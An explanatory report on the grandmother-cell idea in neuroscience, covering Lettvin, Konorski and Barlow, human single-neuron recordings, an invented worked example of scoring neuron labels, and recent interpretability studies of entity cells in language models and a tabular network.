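# Assigning meaning to single neurons: the grandmother cell and revisable interpretations

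## What it means to say that a neuron represents something

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that stands for one particular person or thing, such as one's grandmother, in whatever form they appear. Neuroscientists adopted the term around 1970, half as a joke, and have argued about it since because it raises, in a simple form, a question that applies to every brain cell they record from. If a cell fires at the sight of a face, does it represent the face? The same question now arises for artificial neural networks, which are computer programs made of many simple connected nodes whose connection strengths are learned from examples. Researchers often report nodes "for" edges, words or people. They might mean only that these things activate the node, or they might also be making a claim about what the node does for the rest of the system, which is much harder to prove.

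In this report, a *unit* is a single neuron in a brain or a single node in an artificial network.

### The grandmother cell and its relatives

The name comes from a story that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”*, reprints it from a letter that Lettvin wrote decades later. A neurosurgeon in the Urals, Akakhi Akakhievitch, believes that ideas live in specific cells, and he finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether she appears in the flesh, in a photograph or as a caricature. He then destroys all such cells in the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. Portnoy wakes up and remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but has no idea who cooked them. He remembers a red dress that walked around the house and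 cannot say who wore it. Akakhievitch moves on to grandmother cells. (Gross gives 1967 as the date in his abstract and about 1969 in his text. Roth's novel appeared in 1969, so the later date is the better bet.)

The joke is unclear about what the cells represent, and that confusion never quite went away. Akakhievitch's cells respond to *a* mother, yet after surgery Portnoy has lost only the idea of his own mother and keeps the general idea of a mother. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, finds the same ambiguity in the scientific literature, where researchers used "grandmother cell" both for a cell that responds to my grandmother and for a cell that responds to any grandmother, sometimes side by side. They also didn't settle whether the cell should respond to her voice or the smell of her house as well as to her face. Two researchers who disagreed about whether grandmother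 cells exist could therefore have meant different things by the term.

Lettvin did not know that Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, had already seriously proposed much the same thing. Konorski (1967), in *Some New Ideas Concerning the Physiological Mechanisms of Perception*, started from recordings that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had made in the visual system of cats. Cells in the lateral geniculate body, an early relay station, responded best to small spots. Cells in the first visual area of the cortex responded best to straight lines at a particular angle, and cells in the areas beyond it responded best to corners, or to bars that stopped at one or both ends. Konorski explained this progression by convergence. A group of light-sensitive elements in the retina feeds one spot cell, a row of spot cells feeds one line cell, and two line cells at right angles can feed a corner cell.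 Each higher unit is the top of a pyramid with its base in the retina. Because the same lower units can belong to many pyramids, there can be more pyramids than there are units below.

But people see faces, animals and things on a table rather than corners and bars. The psychologist Donald Hebb had suggested in 1949 that each perception corresponds to an assembly of interconnected cells. Konorski proposed instead that the pyramids continue upwards, with single units at the top that stand for single familiar things. He called these *gnostic units*. He was thinking of immediate recognition, as when we know a voice after a single word, and he pointed out that such recognition tends to come whole or not at all. We may fail to recognise a friend who has grown a beard, or read straight past a misprint, and a sketch of a few lines can be enough to bring a face to mind. We would expect this if many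 inputs converge on a unit that either accepts or rejects a pattern.

It is also roughly what one would expect from Hebb's assemblies, since by Konorski's own account one active cell in an assembly is enough to activate all the others. The psychological evidence therefore does little to distinguish between the two proposals, and Konorski admitted that he had no direct recordings. He also drew support from the fact that brain lesions in particular places leave monkeys and people unable to recognise particular kinds of thing. According to Gross, Konorski expected there to be whole regions of cortex, or "gnostic fields", for faces, places, emotional expressions and so on, and many of the regions he sketched resemble ones that later researchers found.

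Gross has a stake in this history, because his laboratory was the first to report cells in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, that fired selectively to faces and hands. Konorski saw those cells as confirmation. Gross himself is more careful. A strict grandmother cell would respond to one face and only that face, through changes of size, orientation and colour, and most face cells fail that test, since even the choosiest usually respond weakly to several other faces. (Recordings from human patients have since turned up closer candidates.)

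Gross and Barwich disagree about whether Konorski's gnostic units and Lettvin's grandmother cells are the same thing. Gross calls them "virtually identical". Barwich distinguishes them because the grandmother cell belongs to a theory in which simple signals build up step by step into complex ones, whereas gnostic units fit better with small groups of cells that learn associations. On this point Konorski's own text supports Gross, since his pyramid argument is a theory of step-by-step build-up, and a purer one than anything in Lettvin's story. Barwich's view has some support because Konorski also gave gnostic units the job of forming associations with units in other senses, but he added that job to the hierarchy rather than replacing the hierarchy with it.

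The third ancestor is Horace Barlow, a British vision researcher. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969), he recalled that Lettvin's group had announced in 1959 that five classes of cell in the frog's retina each respond to a different pattern in space and time, and that he had believed little of this at first. His *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) went much further and laid down five "dogmas" about single neurons and experience, a position often called the neuron doctrine. According to the boldest, perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of a very large number of high-level neurons, each of which corresponds to a pattern of events about as complex as those a word symbolises. According to another, a high firing rate means high certainty that the neuron's preferred pattern is present.

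A brain like that would resemble a dictionary, with a neuron for each entry. Yet Barlow rejected grandmother cells. According to Gross, he thought that one cell could not capture the many dimensions of a percept, and he wanted a few cells for each. He called them "cardinal" cells because the church has many cardinals but one pope, and William James had imagined in 1890 a single "pontifical" cell to which consciousness attaches. Konorski also expected "a number of equivalent units" for each perception, and Akakhievitch had his 18,000 cells. None of the three held the textbook view, in which only one neuron stands for grandmother and a small stroke could destroy the representation of her.

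### Units, vehicles and contents

A unit's *activity* at any one time is a single number. For a neuron this is usually its firing rate over a short interval, and for an artificial node it is the value the node passes on. *Selectivity* is the degree to which a unit responds to one kind of input and not to others. A grandmother cell must be selective, but it must also keep responding when the grandmother turns her head or puts on a hat. A unit that fired only at one photograph of her would be perfectly selective but would hardly count as a grandmother cell.

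Two further terms, *vehicle* and *content*, come from philosophy. The vehicle is the internal part that represents something, and the content is what it represents. A neuron in the temporal lobe could be a vehicle, and its content could be the grandmother or the proposition that she has come to lunch. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend these terms to researchers who study the inner workings of trained networks, because those researchers tend to use "feature" both for a part of the network, such as a node, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Whether a network represents faces is a question about content, and a yes leaves open whether the vehicle is one unit or ten thousand.

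Williams and colleagues also reserve the word "representation" for a component whose function is to encode information about things outside the system and thereby to drive appropriate behaviour. A unit can be selective without meeting this condition. For example, a unit with no outgoing connections could respond to the grandmother with complete reliability yet have no effect on what the system does. An experimenter could not discover this by recording the unit's responses alone.

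The remaining distinction is between localist and distributed representation. In a *localist* scheme, an interpreter can read the activity of one unit without looking at the others. In a *distributed* scheme, a pattern of activity across many units represents each content, and each unit helps represent many contents. Suppose one cell fires to Anna and Beth, and another fires to Beth and Carol. If the first cell fires, the face could be Anna's or Beth's. Neither cell is specific to Anna, but an interpreter who reads both can identify her, because hers is the only face of the three that makes the first cell fire while the second stays silent.

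The number of cells does not determine whether a scheme is localist or distributed. Akakhievitch's 18,000 neurons form a localist scheme because they all respond in the same way, so he could learn what he wanted to know from any one of them. The extra neurons protect against damage but add no information. In the distributed alternative that Gross describes, one cell responds somewhat more to wrinkles, another to white hair, and another to several different old women, and the grandmother corresponds to a particular pattern across the group. Destroying a few of these cells blurs that pattern slightly and may also blur the patterns that represent other people.

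### Marr's three levels

A label such as "grandmother" joins two different descriptions of a system, and the usual way to distinguish them comes from David Marr, a British theorist of vision. Marr's scheme has three levels, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explain with a cash register. The *computational* level describes what the machine does, which is add numbers. The level of *representation and algorithm* describes how it adds. The register might use decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and if it uses decimals, it adds the last digits first and carries any excess to the next column. The level of *implementation* describes what physically performs these steps, such as gears or silicon. Several algorithms can produce the same sum, and each can run on many kinds of hardware.

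He and colleagues apply the scheme in much the same way to a language model, a network that continues text. The computational claim is that the model completes sentences grammatically. The algorithmic claim is that it finds the sentence's subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb. They classify the claim that a certain set of neurons encodes singular or plural as a claim about implementation.

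Marr (1982), in *Vision*, used the retina for the same purpose. A mathematician can describe part of what it does with the formula ∇²G ∗ I, which blurs the image *I* slightly with a bell-shaped filter *G*, then takes a second derivative to find where brightness changes sharply. A physiologist wants to know how the retina computes this. A chemist who studies receptors may doubt that the formula has much to do with the retina. Marr thought all of them must be satisfied in the end. He was partly answering Barlow, who had claimed that describing how each nerve cell affects and responds to other cells is enough to understand the nervous system. In his reply, reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain looks at what the cells are doing. But he objected that Barlow had left out what the cells' activity is for, so he doubted that even finding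 a grandmother cell would explain much.

Some neuroscientists distrust Marr's levels. Pillow (2024) thinks the scheme clearly suggests that the computational level is superior and that research ought to start there, and remarks that speakers who open a talk with Marr's levels nearly always go on to argue for the computational approach. This may well be a fair reading of Marr, but we can still use the levels to identify which level a claim is about without ranking them.

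The label "this unit represents the grandmother" connects a piece of the implementation, the unit, to an item in some account of how the system recognises people, the content "grandmother". Without some such connection, the middle level stays almost empty. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) makes this point about trained networks. To learn anything about a particular network, somebody has to say what some of its internal numbers stand for. It is true but no use to say that the network's representations are its lists of internal numbers and that its algorithm is the whole sequence of calculations from input to output, because the same is true of every network.

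### Labels as a mapping

A *label* is the content, stated in words, that an interpreter assigns to a unit. In a network of *n* units, *a*ᵢ(*x*) is the activity of unit *i* on input *x*. To label the network, a localist interpreter looks for a function *L* that maps a unit to a content, so that *L*(*i*) might be "grandmother". An interpreter who believes in distributed representation looks for a function that maps the whole list of activities, *a*₁(*x*) to *a*ₙ(*x*), or some part of it, to a content.

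Much confused argument about grandmother cells comes from running together three questions about this mapping.

- Does the unit have a content at all? Someone who thinks that only patterns have contents will say that *L* is undefined for single units, however neatly some of them respond.
- If it has one, which is it? A unit that fires at the grandmother also fires at an old woman, at a face, and at a certain arrangement of light and dark. Each of these is a candidate, and they are different contents.
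- Who or what decides? Perhaps the system settles the matter, and an interpreter can only discover the answer or miss it. Perhaps the interpreter settles it, by choosing the label that best serves an explanation.

Two researchers may both label the same cell "grandmother" but disagree about whether the label is a discovered fact about the brain or just a well-chosen name. Even those who think the system itself determines what a unit represents may disagree about how it does so. Williams and colleagues mention a unit's relation to inputs, behaviour, training examples and other representations as things that might fix its content, and these could give different results.

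A *revisable assignment* is a set of labels that a researcher holds as a working hypothesis and changes when it fails to predict or explain. The phrase describes an attitude to labels, not an established theory, and it doesn't settle who decides what a neuron represents. A researcher who believes there is a fact about what a neuron represents can treat labels as revisable estimates of that fact, while one who thinks it is a matter of explanatory convenience can treat them as revisable tools. If two incompatible labels work equally well, the first researcher must suppose that at least one is wrong, even if nobody ever finds out which, but the second can keep both and use whichever suits the question.

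### An invented example: unit G

Suppose an experimenter finds a unit, G, in a system that recognises people, which could be a brain or an artificial network. She shows the system 100 inputs and counts G as firing whenever its activity passes a fixed threshold. The grandmother and her sister wear glasses in all their pictures.

| Input | Times shown | Times G fires |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of the grandmother | 10 | 9 |
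| The grandmother's written name | 10 | 8 |
| Pictures of her sister | 10 | 6 |
| Pictures of other older women with glasses | 20 | 2 |
| Other inputs | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 25 |

To compare labels she needs a measure of fit. Each label divides the 100 inputs into those it covers, the *positives*, and the rest. A *hit* is a positive on which G fires. *Precision* is the share of G's firings that are hits, and it falls when G fires at things outside the label. *Recall* is the share of positives that are hits, and it falls when G stays silent at things inside the label. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. Since precision is hits/firings and recall is hits/positives, the harmonic mean simplifies to

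F1 = 2 × hits / (firings + positives).

For the label "grandmother", the positives are her 10 pictures and the 10 showings of her name. G fires on 9 of the pictures and 8 of the showings, and on 25 inputs in total, so F1 is (2 × 17)/(25 + 20) = 34/45, or 0.76. "Older woman with glasses" covers the 40 pictures of the grandmother, her sister and the other women, with 9 + 6 + 2 = 17 hits. "Grandmother or her sister" covers 30 inputs, with 23 hits.

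| Label | Positives | Hits | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 20 | 17 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 34/45 = 0.76 |
| Older woman with glasses | 40 | 17 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 34/65 = 0.52 |
| Grandmother or her sister | 30 | 23 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 46/55 = 0.84 |

"Older woman with glasses" does badly because G responds to almost none of the older women with glasses who are not family. This description has as many hits and the same precision as "grandmother", but lower recall.

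These scores depend partly on the experimenter's own choices. She counted the written name as a case of "grandmother", as the idea of a grandmother cell suggests she should. If she had used the label "picture of the grandmother", the name would not have counted and F1 would have dropped to 18/35, or 0.51, although G's behaviour would have been the same. The scores also depend on which inputs she selected. If she had left out the sister, G would have fired 19 times on the remaining 90 inputs. "Grandmother" and "grandmother or her sister" would then both have scored 34/39, or 0.87, because they would have applied to the same inputs, and she would probably have settled on "grandmother".

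With the sister included, the label that fits best is "grandmother or her sister", but most people would probably not choose it. Many would look at the first table and call G a grandmother cell that sometimes fires at the sister by mistake. That description makes the six firings at the sister errors, cases of what philosophers call misrepresentation, while the better-scoring label makes them correct. F1 is calculated from hits and firings and doesn't measure what G's function is, so it remains open whether the difference between 0.84 and 0.76 is a reason to give up the label "grandmother".

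## The view that single neurons have contents of their own

To call G a grandmother cell that sometimes fires at the sister by mistake is to assume that G can be about somebody on its own. Localists defend this assumption. In the earlier notation, they think the function *L* has a value for single units, or at least for many of them.

### What makes a unit localist

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers revived the idea of the grandmother cell in a 2009 article. His central claim is that a unit "codes for one familiar thing", does not directly help to represent anything else, and has an output that we can interpret by itself. Roy (2013) quotes this claim with approval in *An extension of the localist representation theory*.

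According to Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, Bowers accepts that several units may code for the same grandmother, as long as any one of them would be enough to show that she is present. He does not expect single units to code for events, such as grandmother weeping, or for whole sentences. He also limits the theory to familiar things, and in a later blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he insists that nobody ever proposed individual neurons for novel faces or unfamiliar words.

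Asim Roy, who works on information systems, sets an even weaker requirement. In *A theory of the brain*, Roy (2012) requires only that a localist unit have "meaning and interpretation" on a stand-alone basis. His main illustration is a model of reading that James McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1981. Its bottom layer has units for pen strokes, its middle layer for letters in particular positions, and its top layer for words. TIME activates several letter units, and one of them, the unit for an initial T, also responds to TAKE and many other words. Textbooks define distributed representation by this kind of many-to-many relation. Roy still calls the letter units localist, because we can read each one as a letter without looking at the others.

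McClelland himself describes the same model differently. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, a reply to Bowers, Plaut and McClelland argue that a representation is localist or distributed only relative to a set of things. The model's letter layer is localist relative to letters and distributed relative to words. This description and Roy's do not seem to differ on any fact about the model.

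Roy's definition therefore keeps only the claim that a single unit has a label of its own. It allows many units per content and many higher-level contents per unit, and Roy adds that either kind of unit could make up any kind of network. The claim about labels is trivially true of the reading model, because McClelland and Rumelhart labelled the units when they built it. Nobody labelled brain cells in advance, so in the brain the claim has to rest on how cells respond and what they do. Few opponents of grandmother cells would dispute it for simple contents, and Roy counts even retinal cells that detect edges as localist. In the 2013 paper he also counts any cell that responds to a category, such as animals or houses, as evidence for grandmother cells, though such a cell is far less specific than one for a particular old woman.

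Roy (2017), in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, also gives a reason to expect localist codes. Distributed codes are compact, since ten on-off units can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, whereas ten localist units can stand for only ten things. But any area that receives such a pattern has to decode it, and Roy thinks the millions of decoders needed would make the cortex too slow. This argument is less persuasive than it sounds, because a neuron that adds up weighted inputs and fires at a threshold is already a simple decoder. The word units in Roy's favourite model decode patterns of letters in this way.

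### Recordings from patients

The most striking evidence comes from people with epilepsy whose doctors placed electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported neurons there that responded to very different pictures of the same person. One fired at seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. According to Roy, who draws on an account by one of the team, it did not fire at pictures of other actresses or other blonde women.

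Roy collects many of the examples that followed. One hippocampal neuron fired in response to pictures of Halle Berry, even when she was masked as Catwoman, and to her written name. In a later study the researchers showed three pictures of each person and presented the person's name in writing and in a synthetic voice. One neuron responded to Saddam Hussein in all these forms and to nothing else they tried. Another responded to Oprah Winfrey in all these forms, but also, more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg. Yet another responded to the Sydney Opera House from various angles and to the words "Sydney Opera", but not to 50 other landmarks.

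These cells usually stay silent when a patient looks at other things. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (2014) describes a neuron that fired only once every two seconds on average, with 45% of its spikes in response to a picture of Stonehenge and the rest during 11 other pictures or between trials. On average, responsive units in this region react to 1–3% of the pictures. From their firing, researchers could work out which person a patient was looking at but generally not which picture of that person. This is good evidence about content, as far as recordings can provide it, because a cell whose firing depends on the person shown and not on the particular photograph more plausibly represents "Jennifer Aniston" than any particular arrangement of light and dark.

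It is less clear how common such cells are. Roy cites an estimate by Quian Quiroga and colleagues that 40% of cells in the medial temporal lobe have explicit responses of this kind. This is presumably 40% of the cells that responded to at least one picture, since a cell that responds to none provides no evidence that it ignores differences between pictures.

Roy also emphasizes an experiment in which patients controlled these cells by thinking. Cerf and colleagues chose four neurons in each patient that responded to four different images. A screen then showed two of the images on top of each other, and the patient tried to bring out one of them, say Jennifer Aniston, by concentrating on it. Every tenth of a second, a computer adjusted the mixture according to the neurons' firing rates. Patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials, or 69%. Roy compares the firing of the Aniston cell to the patient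 saying "I am thinking about image A". It is impressive that thought alone can drive the cell, but the computer compared firing rates between cells and had only two images to choose from. Patients could therefore succeed even if the Aniston cell also responded to other people they know.

Larger and newer studies mostly examine groups of cells. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients who viewed 100 images, ten from each of ten categories. A classifier trained on the pattern of activity across units could categorise new images. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025), which analysed 721 neurons in 24 people, found that many neurons in each group contributed to encoding five visual categories. *Neuronal allocation and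 sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* (2025), however, found signs that a small minority of neurons fired strongly to certain remembered items, but only in the hippocampus and only for items when firing had also risen during their first presentation. These results do not rule out an Aniston cell, because a pattern across cells can carry a category even if some of those cells can be interpreted alone. They do suggest that such cells are a poor guide to how the region as a whole works. Barwich notes that Quian Quiroga does not regard the neurons he reported as grandmother cells in the original sense.

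### Why finding one such cell implies many

If the brain had one cell for each person, we would not expect anyone to have found the Jennifer Aniston cell. Waydo and colleagues turned this idea into an estimate in 2006.

Let *a* be the probability that a randomly chosen neuron responds to a randomly chosen familiar thing. An experimenter who records 100 neurons and shows pictures of 100 people tests 10,000 neuron-person pairs, so she should expect 10,000*a* responses.

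- The medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons. If just one of them responds to each person, *a* is one in a billion and she should expect 0.00001 responses. She would need about 100,000 such sessions to find one.
- If *a* is 0.002, she should expect 20 responses. The chance that a given neuron responds to at least one of the 100 people is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%.

Researchers regularly find responsive cells, so the truth must be much closer to the second case. Plaut and McClelland cite Waydo and colleagues' estimate that *a* is between 0.2% and 1%. Even at 0.2%, about two million neurons respond to each familiar thing.

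We can also use the same number to work out how many things each neuron responds to. If a person knows *U* things, a typical neuron responds to *aU* of them. If *a* is 0.5% and *U* is between 10,000 and 30,000, that is 50 to 150 things, the same range that Plaut and McClelland report from Quian Quiroga and colleagues.

A neuron like this can easily look like a grandmother cell. A neuron that responds to 0.5% of things might respond to the Sydney Opera House and then be tested on 50 other pictures. If its other preferences are unrelated to the first, there is a 78% chance (0.995⁵⁰) that it responds to none of them. Roy argues that researchers don't need to test a cell on everything, since a cell in a dense code, where most neurons are active for any given thing, would soon respond to something else. He is right about dense codes, but a cell in a sparse distributed code would usually respond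 to nothing else in such a test. Roy sets sparse codes aside because some early proponents of distributed representation held that only dense codes could generalise. Plaut and McClelland deny that their approach depends on dense coding.

A localist can accept two million neurons per person, since Akakhievitch had 18,000 mother cells and more copies would not change the principle. The problem for a localist is that each neuron responds to 50 to 150 things. According to Plaut and McClelland, Bowers answered that these 50 to 150 stimuli might all be the same person. They reply that *a* measures the proportion of *distinct* things to which a neuron responds. If every neuron responded to exactly one thing, *a* could be no more than 1/*U*, and with *a* at 0.2% or higher, a person could know at most 500 things, far fewer than most of us know.

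This reply is strong but not quite conclusive, because it assumes that the people and places in the experiments are typical of everything the patient knows. Experimenters tend to show famous faces and landmarks, and the brain may devote more cells to these than to a neighbour's bicycle. If 100 famous people each had their own 0.2% of the cells, they would take up 20% and leave 80% for everything else. At 1% each, they would take up all of them. Electrodes also tend to miss cells that hardly ever fire, so *a* may be lower than it appears. Localism could therefore still be defended if *a* is at the bottom of the range. There is also, however, direct evidence of cells with more than one preference. Roy himself mentions a neuron that fired at the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, and another that fired at a spider and a snake.

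### "Codes for" and "one thing"

Bowers answers such cases mainly by distinguishing what a neuron *responds to* from what it *codes for*. In the reading model, the word BLUR strongly activates its own unit and partly activates the unit for BLUE, because the words share most of their letters. Nobody concludes that the BLUE unit stands for both words. The Oprah Winfrey cell's weaker response to Whoopi Goldberg may be partial activation of the same kind.

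The comparison is fair, but it works because we already know what the BLUE unit is for. Plaut and McClelland object that Bowers never defines "codes for", and they propose that a unit codes for a thing if the system's knowledge of that thing lies in the unit's connections. In the reading model, if we delete the TIME unit, the model no longer treats TIME as a word, although all its letter units still work. This definition makes Bowers's view coherent, but it also means that recordings are the wrong kind of evidence for it, however selective the cell, because they show only when a cell is active.

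Plaut and McClelland then ask what the "one familiar thing" could be. A grandmother is an easy case, so they consider a piece of toast that Bowers might have eaten on 28 February 2009. He had never seen that slice before, so he could recognise it as toast only because he had seen other slices. A localist theory therefore needs units for classes of things, and it is hard to say which classes. Toast varies by bread, by browning, and by whether it has Marmite on it. Wherever the localist stops adding units, the existing units will fail to mark some distinction that matters on some occasion. If instead each slice ever eaten has its own unit, then recognising a new slice takes the combined activity of many units, and the scheme is no longer localist.

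Bowers's restriction to familiar things explains why an individual slice of toast needs no unit of its own, but not which classes of things have one. He could reply that the brain combines a unit for toast with a unit for Marmite, much as he already allows for grandmother weeping. That would answer much of the objection, although he would still have to explain which units are basic. In any case, the toast argument limits how many contents single units could have, but it does little to show that a person, who has clearer boundaries than a kind of toast, could not be one of them.

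### Removing selective cells

If a cell that codes for a thing holds the system's knowledge of it, the obvious test is to remove the cell. Thomas and French accept that very selective neurons exist but doubt that they have much effect. In their example, a machine chooses a customer's meal, and one extra node only controls a lamp, which is red for pie and green for salad. The lamp tracks the meal but does not influence it, like a unit with no outgoing connections.

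Their main evidence is an earlier study by Thomas, Van Hulle and Vogels. Monkeys had learned to distinguish about 200 pictures of trees from about 200 pictures of other things, including flowers and ferns. Vogels recorded 219 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, 57 of which responded only to trees or only to other things. From these recordings, a Kohonen network, a program that sorts data by similarity, identified which category a monkey had seen with an average accuracy of 83%. Leaving out the 57 selective neurons did not significantly reduce its accuracy, but leaving out 49 neurons that responded to both categories, though more strongly to one, reduced it a lot.

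However, the researchers removed the neurons only from their analysis. The monkeys kept all of theirs, and their brains may not use the same information as the program. Nor were the 57 neurons very good candidates for tree cells. None of them responded to every member of its preferred category, and they generally responded to a smaller share of the pictures than the other neurons did. A classifier will naturally gain little from a cell that fires at just a few trees. (Roy appears to count the same recordings as evidence *for* localist coding.)

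Thomas and French also say they know of no patient who has lost the ability to recognise one familiar person and nobody else. In a review of 79 patients who had trouble with particular categories, the losses covered broad ones, such as living things, or fruit and vegetables. Strokes usually destroy too much tissue to test the idea, so Thomas and French turn to early Alzheimer's disease, where damage can be more local. They expect all the grandmother cells to sit close together, as similar cells do elsewhere in the cortex, and the disease to sometimes destroy only these. But if two million cells respond to grandmother and they are not all in one spot, small lesions would miss most of them. An Alzheimer's patient who fails to recognise one acquaintance is also unlikely to prompt a case report. The absence of such patients is evidence against a small cluster of irreplaceable cells, which Bowers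 never proposed.

Removing units from an artificial network is much easier than removing neurons from a brain. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues deleted units from trained image classifiers and found that a unit's selectivity for one class poorly predicted how much overall accuracy would fall without it. Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied the same year that deleting a selective unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing the overall figure. A test of a supposed grandmother cell should therefore measure recognition of the grandmother.

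### Entity cells in a language model

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched language models for *entity cells*, single neurons that respond to one person, place or other named thing and help the model recall facts about it. Each neuron they studied detects a pattern in the model's internal state and adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by the neuron's activity, to that state.

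To find the cells, they took 200 well-known entities and gave the model short prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every neuron at the last token of the name, a token being a word or a piece of one. They then expressed each activity as *z*, the number of standard deviations above or below the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts, and gave each neuron the score

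*S* = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*),

where the mean and standard deviation are over the prompts about one entity. The top-scoring neuron in the whole network became the candidate for that entity.

This score favours neurons that respond strongly and consistently. It doesn't compare Trump with anyone else, so a neuron that responded to every politician could score just as well. Yona and colleagues also used only two prompts per entity, which makes the denominator unreliable. A neuron with *z* values of 10 and 12 has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores 121. One with values of 3 and 3.01 responds less strongly but scores about 1,800, because its two values happen to be close. The case for entity cells therefore depends mostly on the results of interfering with the candidate neurons.

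They obtained their clearest results in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. The team then multiplied each candidate neuron's activity by numbers from 1 down to −3 and tested the model's knowledge. Multiplying the activity of Barack Obama's candidate neuron by −3 lowered the model's score on facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. By their criteria, 131 of the 200 candidates produced a loss of knowledge specific to the matching entity without disrupting the model generally.

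This is the closest anyone has come to Akakhievitch's operation, though it is not quite the same. Multiplying by −3 makes the cell push the internal state three times as hard in the opposite direction, whereas multiplying by zero would switch the cell off. The reversed push might suppress facts about Obama even if the model could have recalled them well enough without the cell. The result therefore shows that the cell has a specific influence on recall, but it is weaker evidence that recall needs the cell.

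The second intervention was the reverse of the first. The researchers took questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", set the model's state at X to an average over many entities, and then activated one entity's cell. They used only the 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name. A question counted as answered if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. With the right cell activated, the model answered 63.3% of the questions. With a different entity's cell activated, or none, it answered 1.8%. Activating several neurons instead of one hardly helped. The researchers chose the activation strength separately for each entity, from values up to 200, and acknowledge that this may inflate the result, but the gap is still very large.

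The cells are also fairly insensitive to spelling. The team found the same top neuron for most variants and misspellings of "Barack Obama", for "FBI" and its full form, and for "Paris" in several scripts. In a version of the model further trained to follow instructions, the top neuron was the same for 190 of the 200 entities.

Other models gave weaker results. The counts in the table are out of the same 200 entities. An entity passed the injection test if activating its five top-ranked neurons together restored at least 30% of the correct answer's usual probability and did clearly better than the controls.

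| Model | Passed suppression test | Also passed injection test | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

Even the 23 in OLMo are doubtful, because suppressing the target's neuron also harmed the model's knowledge of the control entity. Results for Qwen3-8B, a newer relative of the first model, fell between those for that model and OLMo. Candidates again clustered in early layers, but only 42 entities passed the team's filters.

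Nobody yet knows why the models differ. Yona and colleagues suggest that Qwen's training data may be part of the reason. They also acknowledge that a method that ranks neurons one at a time can miss entities that several neurons represent together. The Llama and Mistral results are consistent with that possibility but do not establish it. In those models, 40 candidates influence recall when the researchers suppress them, but only five entities pass the injection test, even when the researchers activate five neurons at once. Recall may depend on more than five neurons, or on neurons that the score ranks low. Results from one network seem to tell us little about other networks or about brains.

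### A search in networks for tables

Entity cells might exist only in networks that process names. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, studied TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it records from a hospital emergency department and had it predict four outcomes, such as death in hospital or transfer to intensive care. They used diagnostic codes as the candidate contents of its neurons.

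They measured how unusual each neuron's association with each code was compared with other neurons, and defined a neuron's selectivity for a code as that code's share of the neuron's total across all codes. A pure grandmother cell would score close to 1. The highest score was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital malformations, and the best neurons were statistically significant in two of the four tasks. Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found no grandmother cells. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) followed up on a newer version of the network, using a test with fewer assumptions. They found that under 1% of neurons were significantly associated with, and selective for, particular codes.

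These scores depend on the list of codes, as both papers note, because a shorter list divides the total among fewer codes. One of the significant neurons had "transport accidents" as its best match, but Knauer and Rodner think it may respond to signs of a serious chest injury, such as low oxygen. They measured only associations and did not suppress or activate any neuron, so the lamp on the meal machine could also have scored well in their search.

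### Does access amount to representation?

Yona and colleagues describe the Obama cell in Qwen2.5-7B as an access point to facts stored across many other neurons. Even if the cell does everything they report, the localist's claim that it represents Obama goes further.

The cell can be about Obama without containing any facts about him, just as the name "Barack Obama" can. A more serious objection is that something can give access to information about a person without representing that person. The key to a drawer gives access to my grandmother's letters, but we don't say that the key represents her. The cell differs from the key because it also responds to mentions of Obama, in various spellings, and because the model uses its activity to answer questions about him in particular. This comes close to the condition that Williams and colleagues set for representation, that a component should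 have the function of carrying information about something and thereby guiding appropriate behaviour. The experiments show that the cell carries information about Obama and that this information guides the model's behaviour. Whether carrying this information is the cell's *function*, and not just something it happens to do, depends on what makes something a function.

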